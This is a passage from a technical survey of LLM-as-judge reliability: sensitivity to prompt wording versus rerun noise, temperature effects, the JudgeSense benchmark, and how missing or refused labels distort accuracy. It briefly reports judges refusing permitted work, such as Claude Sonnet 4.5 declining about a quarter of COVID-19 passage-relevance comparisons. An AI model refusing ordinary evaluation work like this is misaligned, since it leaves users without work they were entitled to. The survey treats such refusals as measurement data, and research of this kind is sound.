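| Synonyms replace the labels | Different | Same | Uncertain | Same |
| A dilemma retold in the third person, with new labels | Different | Same | Uncertain | Different |
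| Explanation before the verdict | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Asking for the explanation first is a structural change, yet it passes all four checks. The models had the same dilemma, five labels and definitions, and 22.8% of their verdicts changed. Some of this is noise, but the rest can't be attributed to a different question. The verdict does depend on the procedure, and evaluators should report which one they used. But if the same question gets two different answers, at least one of them is wrong or the question has no definite answer.

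### How instructions affect human annotators

If people also change their labels when the instructions change, a change in a model's label is weaker evidence of a fault peculiar to models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to crowd workers and to five open models. The two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it, each had ten versions of the instructions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models labelled each text 100 times per version.

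Li and colleagues then measured how far each change moved the distribution of labels from the one under the original instructions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive. With only ten labels per text, two groups of people would differ noticeably even under the same instructions, and most of the human values were close to 0.3 whatever the change.

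Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms stood out because it raised the human figure to 0.44, within the models' range of 0.35 to 0.48. People apparently treated the new labels as new categories, so it would be unfair to blame a model for doing the same. Reversing the order of the labels in the offensiveness task left the human figure at 0.32, while the models' figures ranged from 0.18 to 0.48. Adding the word "or" to the list of labels moved the models' figures by only 0.03 to 0.10. Li and colleagues conclude that label order and typos affect people less than models.

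Li and colleagues' statistical tests weaken the contrast between people and models. Eight of the 18 changes had a significant effect on people, including the reversed order in the offensiveness task and a typo in the emotion labels. That count may be too high, because the tests treat the texts as independent when each person labelled about 20 of them under a single version. A few unusually strict people in one group could look like an effect of the instructions. Li and colleagues also chose most of the versions so that the models' reactions would range from weak to strong, which exaggerates how much more the models' results varied.

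The human results also affect how we interpret accuracy. Gold labels come from people who followed one set of instructions, so scoring a judge that has a different template means comparing labels produced under different instructions. Li and colleagues found that, for some of the changes, models and people gave more similar labels when both had the same version. An evaluator who knows what the annotators read can give the judge the same definitions and options.

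### Sampling templates instead of choosing one

If each template is one instrument among many, the obvious remedy is to test models with a sample of templates and report the distribution of results. This proposal goes back to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which compared 20 models on 39 tasks using many paraphrases of each instruction. Across 6.5 million instances, the choice of template changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

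Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers who want to know how robust a model is average its performance over a large collection of templates. For someone choosing a model for one application, they recommend comparing the scores that models get when each uses its own best template, since that is the template the person would use. To do this for a judge, an evaluator needs gold labels and a fresh set of items on which to retest the top-scoring template, because the highest of 100 scores on the same items is partly luck.

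The main obstacle is cost. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing one model with 100 templates takes 1.4 million answers. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates the distribution from about 28,000, the cost of two ordinary evaluations. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered different questions. The probability that template $i$ gives a correct answer on item $j$ is

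$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the item is. A template with $\theta=1$ has an 88% chance of success on an easy item with $\beta=-1$ and a 27% chance on a hard one with $\beta=2$.

PromptEval first tries each template on a small share of the items, chosen so that all templates and all items get roughly equal use. It then fits the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results and predicts the answers that nobody collected. If $J$ is the number of items and $\mathcal{J}_i$ is the set on which template $i$ was tried, the template's estimated accuracy is

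$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin\mathcal{J}_i}\hat p_{ij}\right)$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer. The saving comes from sharing information. If a template happened to get mostly hard items, results from other templates reveal that those items were hard, and the estimate allows for it. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates' text, such as line breaks and colons, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates.

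Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, with up to 259 templates per task. They could often estimate the median accuracy well from 200 answers per task, but they needed more to estimate the extremes of the distribution. This is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to know how low accuracy could fall with an unlucky template.

The formula also cannot represent a template that works better on sarcastic comments and worse on quoted slurs, because it gives each template a single value of $\theta$. This limitation matters for judges. The estimated accuracy may still be close, but the method is designed to estimate the distribution of scores, not to find the items whose verdicts flip.

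Maia Polo and colleagues also applied PromptEval to a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the replies of four models of similar ability using 100 templates for its instructions. Some templates raised the scores of all four models, which would not affect a comparison between them, but the ranking still changed in 36% of the templates.

### Which prompts to sample from

There is no list of prompts to sample from in the way a pollster can sample voters from an electoral register. Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of the judge's instructions, then cut them to 100 by deleting versions that were too similar to each other. This gives unusual phrasings more weight than they had among the 10,000, which may not resemble what people write anyway. The 36% therefore describes only those 100 templates, and nobody knows how close it is to the figure for prompts in actual use. Maia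 Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the set of templates is now the key challenge, but note that the choice of each one matters less when there are many.

The faulty JudgeSense template shows how much the mix of templates can affect measured consistency. If it had been one template among ten instead of five, a perfectly consistent judge would have appeared to agree with itself on 80% of pairs, not 60%. This is an extreme case, but any average over templates depends on how many of each kind it includes. Averaging also makes little sense if the templates contain different questions, so the check for equivalence should come before the sampling.

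Sometimes the intended use defines the population of prompts. A platform that runs a single fixed template needs to know how that template performs, and the spread across 100 others matters little in practice. A company whose teams each write their own instructions could sample from those. The population is hardest to define for general claims about a model's stability, because they cover prompts that nobody has written yet. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid such claims by treating their five templates per task as a fixed set and presenting their results as sensitivity to those particular rewordings.

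## Does rewording change verdicts more than repetition does?

Some judges give different verdicts when we repeat the same prompt. Some of their verdicts will also change under a new template, even if the new wording has no effect, so agreement across templates means little until we compare it with agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt.

The correction for repetition noise can be large. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' replies to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Replacing the benchmark's criteria with a set that put accuracy first changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 26.9% of the prompts. But rerunning the two setups unchanged also changed 21.2% and 19.3% of the outcomes, so only 6.7 of the 26.9 percentage points exceeded the noise.

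In another setup, Yorke told the judge that the task was coding assistance, and 23.3% of outcomes changed. About four fifths of these changes were noise. On the prompts that were actually about coding, the added description had no effect distinguishable from that of a rerun.

A study that runs each template once can't separate the effect of rewording from the variation that repetition alone would produce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models the sources of error in benchmark scores, points out that this variation, the noise floor, can't be calculated from single runs. The brittleness scores in *Brittlebench* are therefore only upper limits.

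### Subtracting self-agreement

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a judge gives an item label $k$ under one template, and $q_k$ the probability under another. If the calls are independent, two calls under the first template agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, two under the second with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and one call under each with probability $\sum_k p_kq_k$. Subtracting the mean self-agreement from the agreement across templates gives

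$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

Suppose that a model answers YES with probability 0.9 under Template A and 0.7 under Template B, and otherwise answers NO. Verdicts from different templates agree with probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Two verdicts from the same template agree with probability 0.82 under A and 0.58 under B, for a mean of 0.70. Rewording therefore lowers agreement by 0.04, since 34% of verdict pairs from different templates conflict, compared with an average of 30% when the template is simply repeated.

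Both templates have to be repeated for this to work. If the evaluator repeated only Template B, the difference would be 0.66 - 0.58 = +0.08, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the judge more consistent. The choice of baseline also affects Yorke's results. Asking GPT-4.1 for the label without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes. The excess over noise is 20.5 points if we use only the original setup as the baseline, 36.0 if we use only the new one, and 28.2 if we average the two.

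Under this formula, the expected difference is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Almost any change of wording will shift the probabilities slightly, so a large enough study will find a statistically significant effect even if it is too small to matter. It is more useful to test whether the loss of agreement exceeds some minimum. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 0.02 for *JudgeSense*. With two labels, the loss on an item is the square of the shift in the probability of YES. An average loss of 0.02 could therefore mean that the probability moved by about 14 percentage points on every item, or that it moved from 0 to 1 (or the reverse) on 2% of the items and stayed the same on the rest.

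### How temperature affects the comparison

Suppose the probability of YES is 0.55 under one template and 0.45 under the other, and NO is the only other label. If the system samples labels from these probabilities, agreement is 0.495 across templates and 0.505 within them, a difference of -0.01. If it always picks the more likely label, the first template returns YES every time and the second returns NO every time. Agreement is then 0 across templates and 1 within them, a difference of -1, even though the probabilities are the same.

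Lowering the temperature can also reduce the measured effect of wording. In the earlier example, YES was the likelier label under both templates, so a system that always takes the likelier label returns YES under both, and the difference of -0.04 disappears. Whether a lower temperature raises or lowers the measured effect depends on how many items have a likelier label that changes between templates.

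Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, tested this on two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT. The models compared pairs of answers for 40 items, using 48 wordings, both answer orders and four calls per combination. The study measured prompt dependence as the average squared distance between each prompt's label distribution and the mean distribution. With two prompts, this equals half the loss in the formula above.

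When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the noise between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but prompt dependence rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. Gemma's prompt dependence rose less, by 0.014. Both models' prompt dependence also rose in later tests on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts. Raw agreement across Qwen's prompts improved from 0.57 to 0.71 in the same runs, which on its own would wrongly suggest that lowering the temperature had made Qwen less sensitive to wording.

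A second mistake is to estimate each prompt's label distribution from a handful of calls and then compare the estimates. Even identical prompts will produce slightly different samples, and a simple calculation counts that difference as an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen identical prompts under different names, so the true prompt dependence was zero. With two calls per combination, the simple estimate was 0.041. Using only agreement between separate calls, as in the formula above, brought it to -0.005. In another comparison, Qwen3.6 initially looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3, mainly because its calls were noisier, and the same correction reversed their order.

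### Why temperature zero still leaves noise

As described earlier, server load can change a judge's verdicts even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*, reject the popular explanation that such changes come mainly from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work. They say the model's usual calculations contain almost no steps that depend on that order. The effect of server load also occurs on ordinary processors, not just graphics chips.

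Differences between hardware versions may also contribute, as may the design of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their sub-networks. The choice of sub-network can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. Ayyagari (2026) raises both hypotheses in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but does not test them. Yorke cites earlier work in which open models showed no variation at temperature 0 when researchers ran them on their own machines, which fits the idea that much of the noise comes from shared servers.

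Run-to-run noise varies greatly between judges. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.7%, depending on the benchmark. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the way the platform serves them.

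Yorke's 21.2% is higher still, partly because of the study's design. The two models compared were almost equally good, so many calls were close, and each outcome combined two verdicts, one for each order of the replies. On prompts where an earlier run had ended in an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where that run had strongly favoured one reply.

Yorke's results also fit the earlier suggestion that a judge is noisier when it writes its reasoning before its verdict. Rerunning GPT-4.1 changed between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes when it reasoned first, depending on the setup, and between 2.0% and 7.0% when it returned only a label. However, the label-only judge also called far more ties, and some of its prompts left out other instructions, so Yorke cannot attribute the whole difference to the missing reasoning.

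### What JudgeSense found

*JudgeSense* is the largest direct comparison of rewording and repetition. Bellibatlu and colleagues first published it in April 2026 and have since rebuilt it. It contains 880 items across four tasks, taken from existing datasets with human labels. Each task has five templates of one or two sentences, giving ten possible pairs. Each item is assigned one pair, and the judge labels the item twice under each wording. Typical wordings for the factual task are "Is this statement factually correct?" and a request to fact-check the statement below.

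The comparison covered 25 judges, all run at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting. The table gives the average loss, which is mean self-agreement minus agreement across wordings.

| Task | Options | Items | Judges included | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
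| Say whether a statement is true | YES or NO | 250 | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better chatbot reply | A or B | 130 | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 250 | 24 | 0.034 | No |

Rewording therefore changed verdicts more than repetition did on all four tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when the prompt was identical but only 79.2% when it was reworded. Repetition alone changed the verdicts of Yorke's judge much more, because that judge wrote out its reasoning first, while the judges in *JudgeSense* mostly returned a single word or number.

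The last column depends on whether the judges count as independent. The 25 models come from eight vendors, and seven are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so seven Qwen models that respond similarly to a wording are not seven independent pieces of evidence. If Bellibatlu and colleagues treat all the judges as independent, every task passes the threshold. When they group the judges by vendor, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and only coherence and factual accuracy pass.

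The result for preference narrowly misses significance after correction for four comparisons. The printed p-value of 0.042 matches an uncorrected test, and the correction would raise it to about 0.08.

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed. They also warn against reading much into any single judge's result on a single task, because 36 of these 87 results were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size reported.

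### The floor on self-agreement

The number of judges in the table varies because Bellibatlu and colleagues left out any result where self-agreement was below 0.90. This removed 11 of 98 results, six of them for coherence. Two of the coherence results show why they were concerned:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Self-agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
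| DeepSeek V4 Flash, version of 31 July | 0.628 | 0.630 | 0.002 |

According to the last column, Llama is one of the judges most sensitive to wording and DeepSeek is barely affected by it. But DeepSeek's ratings agreed slightly less often across wordings than Llama's did. They already varied so often on identical prompts that rewording could add little disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat such a result as uninformative, not as evidence of stability.

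The result could also mean that wording had little effect on DeepSeek, since by the formula a loss near zero means that the two wordings produced almost the same distribution of ratings. If DeepSeek were set to always give its most likely rating, the same small shifts could still change many of its ratings. Someone who needs one reliable rating per summary would have trouble with either judge, but repeating the prompt and averaging the ratings would help only with DeepSeek.

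A floor on self-agreement affects the loss, because self-agreement is part of how the loss is calculated. Without the floor, the loss for coherence falls from 0.181 to 0.158 and the loss for relevance rises from 0.034 to 0.039. The order of the tasks stays the same.

### How much of the coherence result comes from the scale

Coherence was the only task with five options, and more options mean more boundaries for a rating to cross. Suppose a judge places texts evenly along a line, and a new wording moves each text by 5% of the line's length. About 20% of the texts would change label if the line were divided into five equal bands, which have four boundaries, but only about 5% would if it were divided into two.

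To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low". The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or from three times the loss for factual accuracy to about 1.3 times. A different cutoff would have removed a different share of the excess, but most of it apparently came from the number of points on the scale. Many of the changes were also small. The median judge gave the same rating under both wordings 76% of the time, but its quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less, was 0.82.

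Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a paper on a RAND Corporation testing tool. Their four judges were fairly robust on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, but more fragile when they graded school essays from 1 to 6. The lowest score after paraphrasing was 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the essays. The score counted exact matches with an expected grade, which are harder to achieve on a six-point scale than with yes-or-no labels. The judges' average errors on the essays were between a quarter and half of a point. Each test used only ten essays, and the paraphrases changed the essays, not the template.

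A binary scale can hide a drop in the judge's confidence that might move a rating from 5 to 4 on a five-point scale. The small losses on the two-option tasks could therefore mean that the judges were stable or that two options were too coarse to show the change. Merging ratings makes sense if the decision is binary anyway, but it discards information that a moderator could use to find borderline comments.

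The coherence task itself may also be a problem. Only six of the 25 judges matched the human ratings on more than 40% of the summaries, while a judge that always answered 4 would have matched 35%. Each human rating was the average of three people's ratings, rounded to a whole number, so some summaries probably had no clear rating.

### Model size and the agent harness

Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters give some evidence on the effect of size, because they come from the same vendor and generation. The next table shows agreement across wordings, with the loss in brackets where self-agreement was at least 0.90.

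| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.704 (0.272) |
| Factual accuracy | 0.852 (0.060) | 0.888 (0.042) | 0.952 (0.044) |
| Preference | 0.769 | 0.869 (0.050) | 0.954 (0.027) |
| Relevance | 0.870 (0.032) | 0.932 (0.004) | 0.952 (0.036) |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that model size did not predict stability. This is correct for the loss, and on relevance the largest model had the largest loss. But agreement across wordings rose with size on every task. Larger models were also more consistent on identical prompts, so subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement on identical prompts cancelled much of the improvement. Someone using a single template and a single call would have got more dependable verdicts from the 32B model. Part of its advantage on preference and relevance came from producing fewer unreadable outputs, which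 count as disagreements here, but this explains little of the gain on coherence.

The way a judge is run can also change the estimate. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, the software that lets a model carry out longer tasks, instead of calling the model directly. The estimated loss shrank by 40% to 86%, depending on the task. For factual accuracy, it fell from 0.044 to 0.010 even though the judge became less consistent. Agreement across wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900, and the loss shrank only because self-agreement fell further, from 1.000 to 0.910.

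The harness does not let users set the temperature, so extra randomness probably explains some of this. It also sent the items in batches of fifty, so its prompts differed from those containing a single item, although Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the route to the model as the only difference. Whatever the cause, an estimate from direct calls may not apply to the same model inside a larger system.

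### What JudgeSense leaves open

The benchmark includes no OpenAI models, because Bellibatlu and colleagues could access them only through a subscription tool that hides the settings. All the prompts and texts are in English. Nobody independently checked that the wordings mean the same thing, so some of the loss could come from small differences in meaning, for example between "accurate" and "factually correct". The twenty templates are short, whereas a moderation policy can run to several pages, and the study doesn't show how much rewording such a policy would matter.

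The benchmark's history is another reason for caution. Besides containing the reversed template, the first version always placed the correct answer first in the two comparison tasks, so a judge that answered A every time looked accurate and perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues also concluded early on, from three models from a single vendor, that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that conclusion when the wider comparison showed that the two mattered about equally. The current version presents each pair of answers in both orders, and the raw outputs are public, which makes similar faults easier to find.

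### The Coin Flip Judge?

In a smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. Most of this disagreement came from a minority of questions, and about a third of the questions produced the same verdict all 50 times. Yagubyan randomly varied the order of the answers between calls, so the prompts were not strictly identical, and order may explain some of the disagreement. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

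Yagubyan then tried a second template on ten of the questions, with 20 calls per template and judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing majorities is a sensible way to reduce noise, because an occasional stray verdict can't change the result.

Still, 20 cases is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 20 runs from about 11% to 47%, even if we treat the cases as independent, and they come from only ten questions. Yagubyan also doesn't report how often two sets of 20 calls under the same template would have different majorities. On a close question, where the true probability of one verdict is 0.55, this would happen about 29% of the time. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it was not a pure paraphrase. The study suggests that repeating a prompt many times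 does not remove its dependence on the template, but it can't establish how common the problem is.

Newer models may be steadier on short verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran five of them, including GPT-5.5, three times on 100 moral scenarios that required a binary verdict. Depending on the model and settings, the verdict varied between runs on zero to seven scenarios. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict to both wordings for nine or ten of them. With only ten pairs, one changed verdict moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points, so the study can't show whether rewording had more effect than repetition.

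### How many repeats and templates are enough

Separating the effect of rewording from that of repetition takes at least two calls under each of two templates, or four calls per item. With fewer templates or repeats, one of the two effects goes unmeasured. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 answers twice with the same prompt and gave identical scores, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. This result does not show whether the scores would change under another wording.

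Four calls per item give an unbiased estimate, but a precise one requires more items. For a judge that never varies on an identical prompt, the loss of agreement from rewording is the share of items whose verdicts flip, and detecting a loss of 0.02 with 80% power takes roughly 400 items. A noisier judge requires far more. On factual accuracy, one DeepSeek judge in *JudgeSense* had self-agreement of 0.908, and its confidence interval for 250 items was 0.072 wide. At that level of noise, detecting the same loss would take about 1,650 items.

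Whether to add more repeats depends on the question. Feng and colleagues show that the smallest detectable prompt effect, for a fixed set of items and templates, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{R\sqrt{NK}}$$

where $R$ is the number of repeats, $N$ the number of items and $K$ the number of templates. Doubling the repeats halves the smallest detectable effect, while doubling the items or the templates reduces it by only about 30%. For an evaluator who wants to know whether these particular templates differ on these particular items, extra repeats are therefore a good use of money.

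A researcher who wants an average that holds for other items and wordings should spend the money differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into its sources. For one judge at one temperature, the formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{template}}}{NK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NKR}$$

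Repeats reduce only the last term, which is usually small because it is also divided by the number of items and templates. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, Messing projected that using three templates and three judges, with one run each, would cut the standard error by 49% relative to one template and one judge, at nine times the cost. Five templates, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain came from the extra judges, since wording contributed little to the error on this benchmark.

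Two templates can show that a judge is sensitive to one particular change, but not how sensitive it is to rewording in general. Even five give only a rough estimate. If template effects are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance with five templates, about 47% with ten, and about 29% with 24.

A reasonable design for most studies starts with a pilot in which a few hundred items are each judged twice under each of five to ten templates. If self-agreement is close to 1, the main study can use single calls and cover more templates or items instead. If it is much lower, the main study also needs repeated calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge to report how often verdicts change. The repeats should cover every template, since Yorke found that noise under different instructions ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% for the same model.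 They should also use the temperature and software of the final system. Calls with different templates should be sent in mixed order, so that effects of server load are not mistaken for effects of wording.

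## How should outputs without a valid label be counted?

The agreement measures described so far assume that every prompt returns a valid label. When some prompts don't, the evaluator needs a rule for counting the outputs without one. The choice of rule can change a judge's scores more than paraphrasing the prompt does, and it can reverse the ranking of two templates.

### Why a label may be missing

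Besides refusals and malformed outputs, technical failures such as a timeout or a limit on reply length can stop an answer from arriving or cut it short. A better parser may recover the label from a malformed output, and resending the request may fix a timeout, but neither helps much with a refusal.

A judge may also answer "unsure". If the prompt lists "unsure" as an option, the answer is a valid label and counts towards coverage. The moderator still can't learn from it whether the comment is toxic, so evaluators should report its frequency separately. If the prompt allows only YES and NO, "unsure" is a malformed output.

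Refusals and malformed outputs are harder to separate in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an output as a refusal only if the provider flags it as one, and providers use different codes for this. A program that recognises only one provider's code would report no refusals from the others. A refusal written in ordinary prose, such as a judge's statement that it can't assess medical claims, counts as malformed if the provider doesn't flag it.

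It is easy to confuse a judge's admission of doubt with an answer the parser couldn't read. *JudgeSense* describes the label UNCLEAR as something that judges returned, including five judges on the coherence task. But those five are also the only judges with any malformed output on that task, so UNCLEAR may be the parser's marker for an answer it couldn't read.

A refusal can also look like a technical error. In DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, which tests whether an AI agent declines harmful requests, a judge labels the agent's responses SAFE or UNSAFE. A content filter sometimes blocks the request to the judge and returns an error code. DataRobot marks these cases as inconclusive, because a score of zero would mean UNSAFE and count a failure on the judge's side against the agent.

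Some items never reach the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of credit during the preference task, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 44 of 260 comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 170. The unattempted comparisons are not refusals or malformed outputs, and they don't belong in a coverage figure for attempted items. Readers still need to know about them, since the first 44 comparisons may not resemble the other 216.

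### What coverage means here

If an evaluator attempts $N$ items and gets $V$ valid labels, of which $C$ are correct, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{V}{N},\qquad \text{accuracy on valid labels}=\frac{C}{V},\qquad \text{correct labels over all items}=\frac{C}{N}$$

"Coverage" has a different meaning in selective classification, where it is the share of predictions a system keeps after withholding its least confident ones. The designer can lower coverage on purpose to raise accuracy. Here, most missing labels are unintended failures.

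Here, 95% coverage means that 95% of the comments got exactly one label, whether or not it was right. In conformal prediction, a system returns a set of labels, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. A conformal method could therefore reach 95% coverage by returning both "toxic" and "not toxic" for most comments.

### When coverage reverses a comparison

Suppose that an evaluator tries two templates on the same 1,000 comments:

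| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | 950 | 700 |
| Correct labels | 855 | 651 |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy on valid labels | 90% | 93% |
| Correct labels over all items | 85.5% | 65.1% |
| Worst-case bounds on accuracy | 85.5–90.5% | 65.1–95.1% |

Template 2 looks better if we consider only valid labels, and much worse if we consider all comments. The last row shows what accuracy could have been if every comment had received a label. Let $v$ be the coverage, $a_1$ the accuracy on valid labels and $a_0$ the accuracy that the judge would have had on the missing ones. Overall accuracy is then

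$$A=v\,a_1+(1-v)\,a_0$$

Nobody knows $a_0$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$v\,a_1\;\le\;A\;\le\;v\,a_1+(1-v)$$

For Template 1, the lower bound is 855 out of 1,000, and adding the 50 missing labels gives an upper bound of 905. For Template 2, the bounds are 651 and 951. The width of each interval is the share of labels that are missing. Including sampling error would widen it further.

The intervals overlap, so the bounds alone can't show which template would be more accurate with full coverage. Whatever the results on Template 1's 50 missing comments, Template 2 would be ahead if it labelled more than 85% of its own 300 correctly, and behind if it labelled less than 68% correctly. If Template 2 tends to fail on the hardest comments, its accuracy on the missing ones may be below 68%.

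It also helps to compare the templates on the comments that both labelled. Suppose that Template 1 labelled all 700 comments that Template 2 did and got 665 right. Its accuracy on those comments is 95%, higher than Template 2's 93%. Its overall accuracy of 90% is lower only because it also labelled 250 harder comments, of which it got 190 right.

Which template is better for someone using the labels depends on how much worse a wrong label is than an extra review. Template 1 gives 95 wrong labels and leaves 50 comments for people to review, while Template 2 gives 49 wrong labels and leaves 300. If the reviewers are always right, Template 2 is better when avoiding one wrong label is worth more than about 5.4 extra reviews. A platform that automatically bans users might accept the extra reviews, but a researcher counting toxic comments probably wouldn't.

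### Gaps add up across templates

With several templates, the missing labels may fall on different items. If template $k$ has coverage $v_k$, the share of items with a valid label under all $m$ templates is at least

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\sum_{k=1}^{m}(1-v_k)\right)$$

If five templates each have 95% coverage, as few as 75% of the items may have a valid label from all five, because each template could miss a different 5%. That figure rises to about 77% if the gaps are independent and 95% if all the templates miss the same items. An evaluator who reports 95% coverage for each template and then computes the unanimous share on the common items may have dropped a quarter of the data without reporting it.

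The same thing happens when one result requires several labels. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people deserved in short stories. In one story, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier all play a part in a strike that injures some workers. They excluded invalid answers when calculating accuracy. They also measured whether each model ranked the people in a story as human annotators did, and a single invalid answer removed the whole story from that measure. With three people per story and 95% valid answers, between 5% and 15% of the stories would drop out.

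### Missing labels are not a random sample

Leaving out missing labels would do little harm if they were a random sample of the items. By the formula above, accuracy on valid labels exceeds overall accuracy by

$$a_1-A=(1-v)(a_1-a_0)$$

which is zero if the judge would have done equally well on the missing items. If Template 2 would have got only 60% of its missing comments right, its true accuracy is 83.1%, and the reported 93% is almost ten points too high. There is little reason to assume that the difference is zero, because missing labels seem to depend on the topic, the wording and the requested format.

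The relevance task in *JudgeSense* shows most clearly how topic affects refusals. The judges were asked to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other 23 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had no flagged refusals. Neither Sonnet nor Opus refused anything on the other three tasks. A user who tested Sonnet only on general facts would therefore not have known that it would refuse some requests to judge medical texts.

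How a prompt presents the same information can matter even more. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested 14 models for bias using 100 everyday dilemmas. The direct version of each dilemma stated the gender and the racial or religious group of four people. In the puzzled version, the model had to work these out from logical clues. The model was then asked, for example, whether a particular person could be the friend who was bullying students, and the only permitted answers were yes and no.

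Gemma-2-9B gave no valid answer to 99.2% of these questions in the direct version, but to only 3.4% with easy puzzles. Command-R7B showed a similar drop, from 91.3% to 0.8%, on another question, which asked what should be done if a particular person was the one described. The puzzle is a much larger change than a paraphrase. Shafiei and colleagues also count refusals and invalid answers together, so the figures don't show how often the models refused. A simple formatting problem is an unlikely explanation, though, because both versions asked for the same two answers.

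Most of the other models nearly always answered, and disguising the topic didn't always raise coverage. On the second question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no missing answers in the direct version, but 9.4% were missing with hard puzzles. So an evaluator can't tell in advance which version of a prompt will lose more labels.

The rate of malformed outputs also depends on the prompt's wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Sonnet's relevance verdicts under the two wordings assigned to each item. Excluding refusals, 32.7% of outputs were malformed under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Each figure combines several templates, so neither can be attributed to a particular sentence. But two of the five relevance templates ask for A or B without forbidding any other text, which they had already identified as a risk.

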